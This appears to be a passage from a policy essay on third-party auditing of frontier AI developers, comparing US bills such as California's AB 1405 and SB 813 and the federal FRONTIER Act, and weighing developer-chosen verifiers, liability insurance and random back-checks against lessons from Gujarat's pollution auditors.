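The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further than California by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026 to succeed a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI. The bill is still a proposal, so for now only states impose binding audit duties on these companies in the US.

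Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

In June 2026, Anthropic published its own proposal, which the Assembly committee's analysis quotes at length. The proposal would require developers to engage an independent evaluator who sees the unredacted risk report and can use the company's most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. The company generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, apart from confidential information. This would remove one of the most common limits on testing by private evaluators today, but the developer would still choose the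 evaluator.

### Whether developers would choose lenient verifiers

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) point out that governments understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes an alternative in which the government decides what outcomes it wants, licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and companies opt in because a certificate earns trust and makes their legal position clearer. Under this arrangement, no organisation certifies a system it built. Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, takes no money from AI companies.

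The AI Frontiers essay accepts much of the reasoning but objects to who picks the verifier. If developers choose and pay, strict verifiers lose customers to lenient ones, so competition meant to raise standards lowers them. The essay describes SB 813 as a failed bill, but only the version with the liability shield failed.

Gujarat strongly supports the objection. The auditors there were licensed and private, and competition among them drove prices below the cost of doing the work. Before 2008, CDO underwriters could shop around among rating agencies in the same way. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would not have stopped either practice, because an auditor that knows a bad result will lose it next year's contract doesn't need a bonus to report a good one.

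Supporters reply that the state can withdraw a verifier's licence, and that a verifier with a few famous clients has a reputation to lose, whereas the auditors in Gujarat were little known. The licence argument is weak on its own, because Gujarat's regulator could also decertify auditors but, without back-checks, had no good way of knowing which ones deserved it.

The argument from reputation is stronger for opt-in certificates, because they are worth buying only if people believe them. A factory in Gujarat wanted paperwork to satisfy a regulator, while an AI company selling to hospitals or banks may want a certificate that its customers trust. That could lead developers to choose strict verifiers, but only if customers can tell strict ones from lenient ones. Someone would have to publish how often each verifier's findings turned out to be wrong, and no current American scheme for AI does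 that. The argument is also weaker where audits are compulsory, as in Illinois, because a company that didn't want a certificate has an incentive to look for the most lenient verifier.

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and to charge careless companies more. If the insurer also hired the auditors, they would be paid by a company that wants accurate findings.

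The strength of that incentive depends on the size of the policy. If an insurer covers up to $1 billion each for a careful developer with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one with a 2% chance, its expected payouts are $5 million and $20 million a year. Confusing the two costs the insurer about $15 million a year, which is enough to pay for a serious audit. But if the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the difference to the public is $1.5 billion a year, a hundred times as much, so the insurer would rationally stop investigating long before the public wanted it to.

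Insurers would also have little data to work from, since loss data for AI go out of date quickly and don't exist for the worst harms. Having capital at risk doesn't guarantee good judgment. The insurance group AIG sold protection on collateralized debt obligations and needed a government rescue in 2008.

Insurance looks better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent losing a customer's money, because claims would soon show which insurers and auditors had judged well. For catastrophes, it mainly changes who pays the auditor. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would also achieve this useful change, without anyone having to price a disaster that has never happened.

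### Who would check the auditors

The schemes differ most in what they would let anyone learn about the auditors' own accuracy.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Independent repeat of findings | Published data on later outcomes | Inspection of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's experimental system | Random assignment | Yes, 20% of readings | Only through the researchers' survey | Yes, through the back-checks |
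| AB 1405 | The audited company | Not required | None | Possible after a complaint |
| SB 813 | The audited company | Not required | None | Agency can withdraw a designation, but has no duty to inspect |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | The company, under standard terms | Not specified | Public assessments of audit quality | Yes, by an auditor of auditors |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, or auditors it hires | If the insurer wants one | Claims, if the law makes insurers publish them | By the insurer |

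Neither Californian law provides for back-checks. Relying on complaints is a poor substitute, because the people best placed to notice a lenient audit are the auditor, who wrote it, and the client, who benefits from it. AB 1405 protects the auditor's employees if they speak up, but an audit can be careless without anyone acting dishonestly, and the employees may not realise that a finding is wrong.

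Outsiders will also learn little from the paperwork. Under AB 1405, the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it. Under SB 813, an independent verification organization's yearly report covers its methods and funding, but not how its past verdicts turned out. Illinois will at least require developers to publish the auditor's report.

California could still add back-checks without a new law. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, and AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards for registered auditors. It could plausibly require each IVO to let another redo a random sample of its findings every year, and publish each IVO's error rate. Auditors must keep their documents for ten years, so a second team could check whether the evidence on file supports the findings. It could rerun the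 tests only if a copy of the model had been preserved.

Confidentiality would be the main obstacle to having a second team back-check an audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 allowed auditors to show a client's confidential information to organisations that carry out quality-control reviews. The enacted law dropped the entire confidentiality section, including that permission, so a second team's access to the evidence may depend on the contract between the auditor and the developer. A developer could insist on a contract that forbids this, unless the agency requires access for back-checks as a condition of designation.
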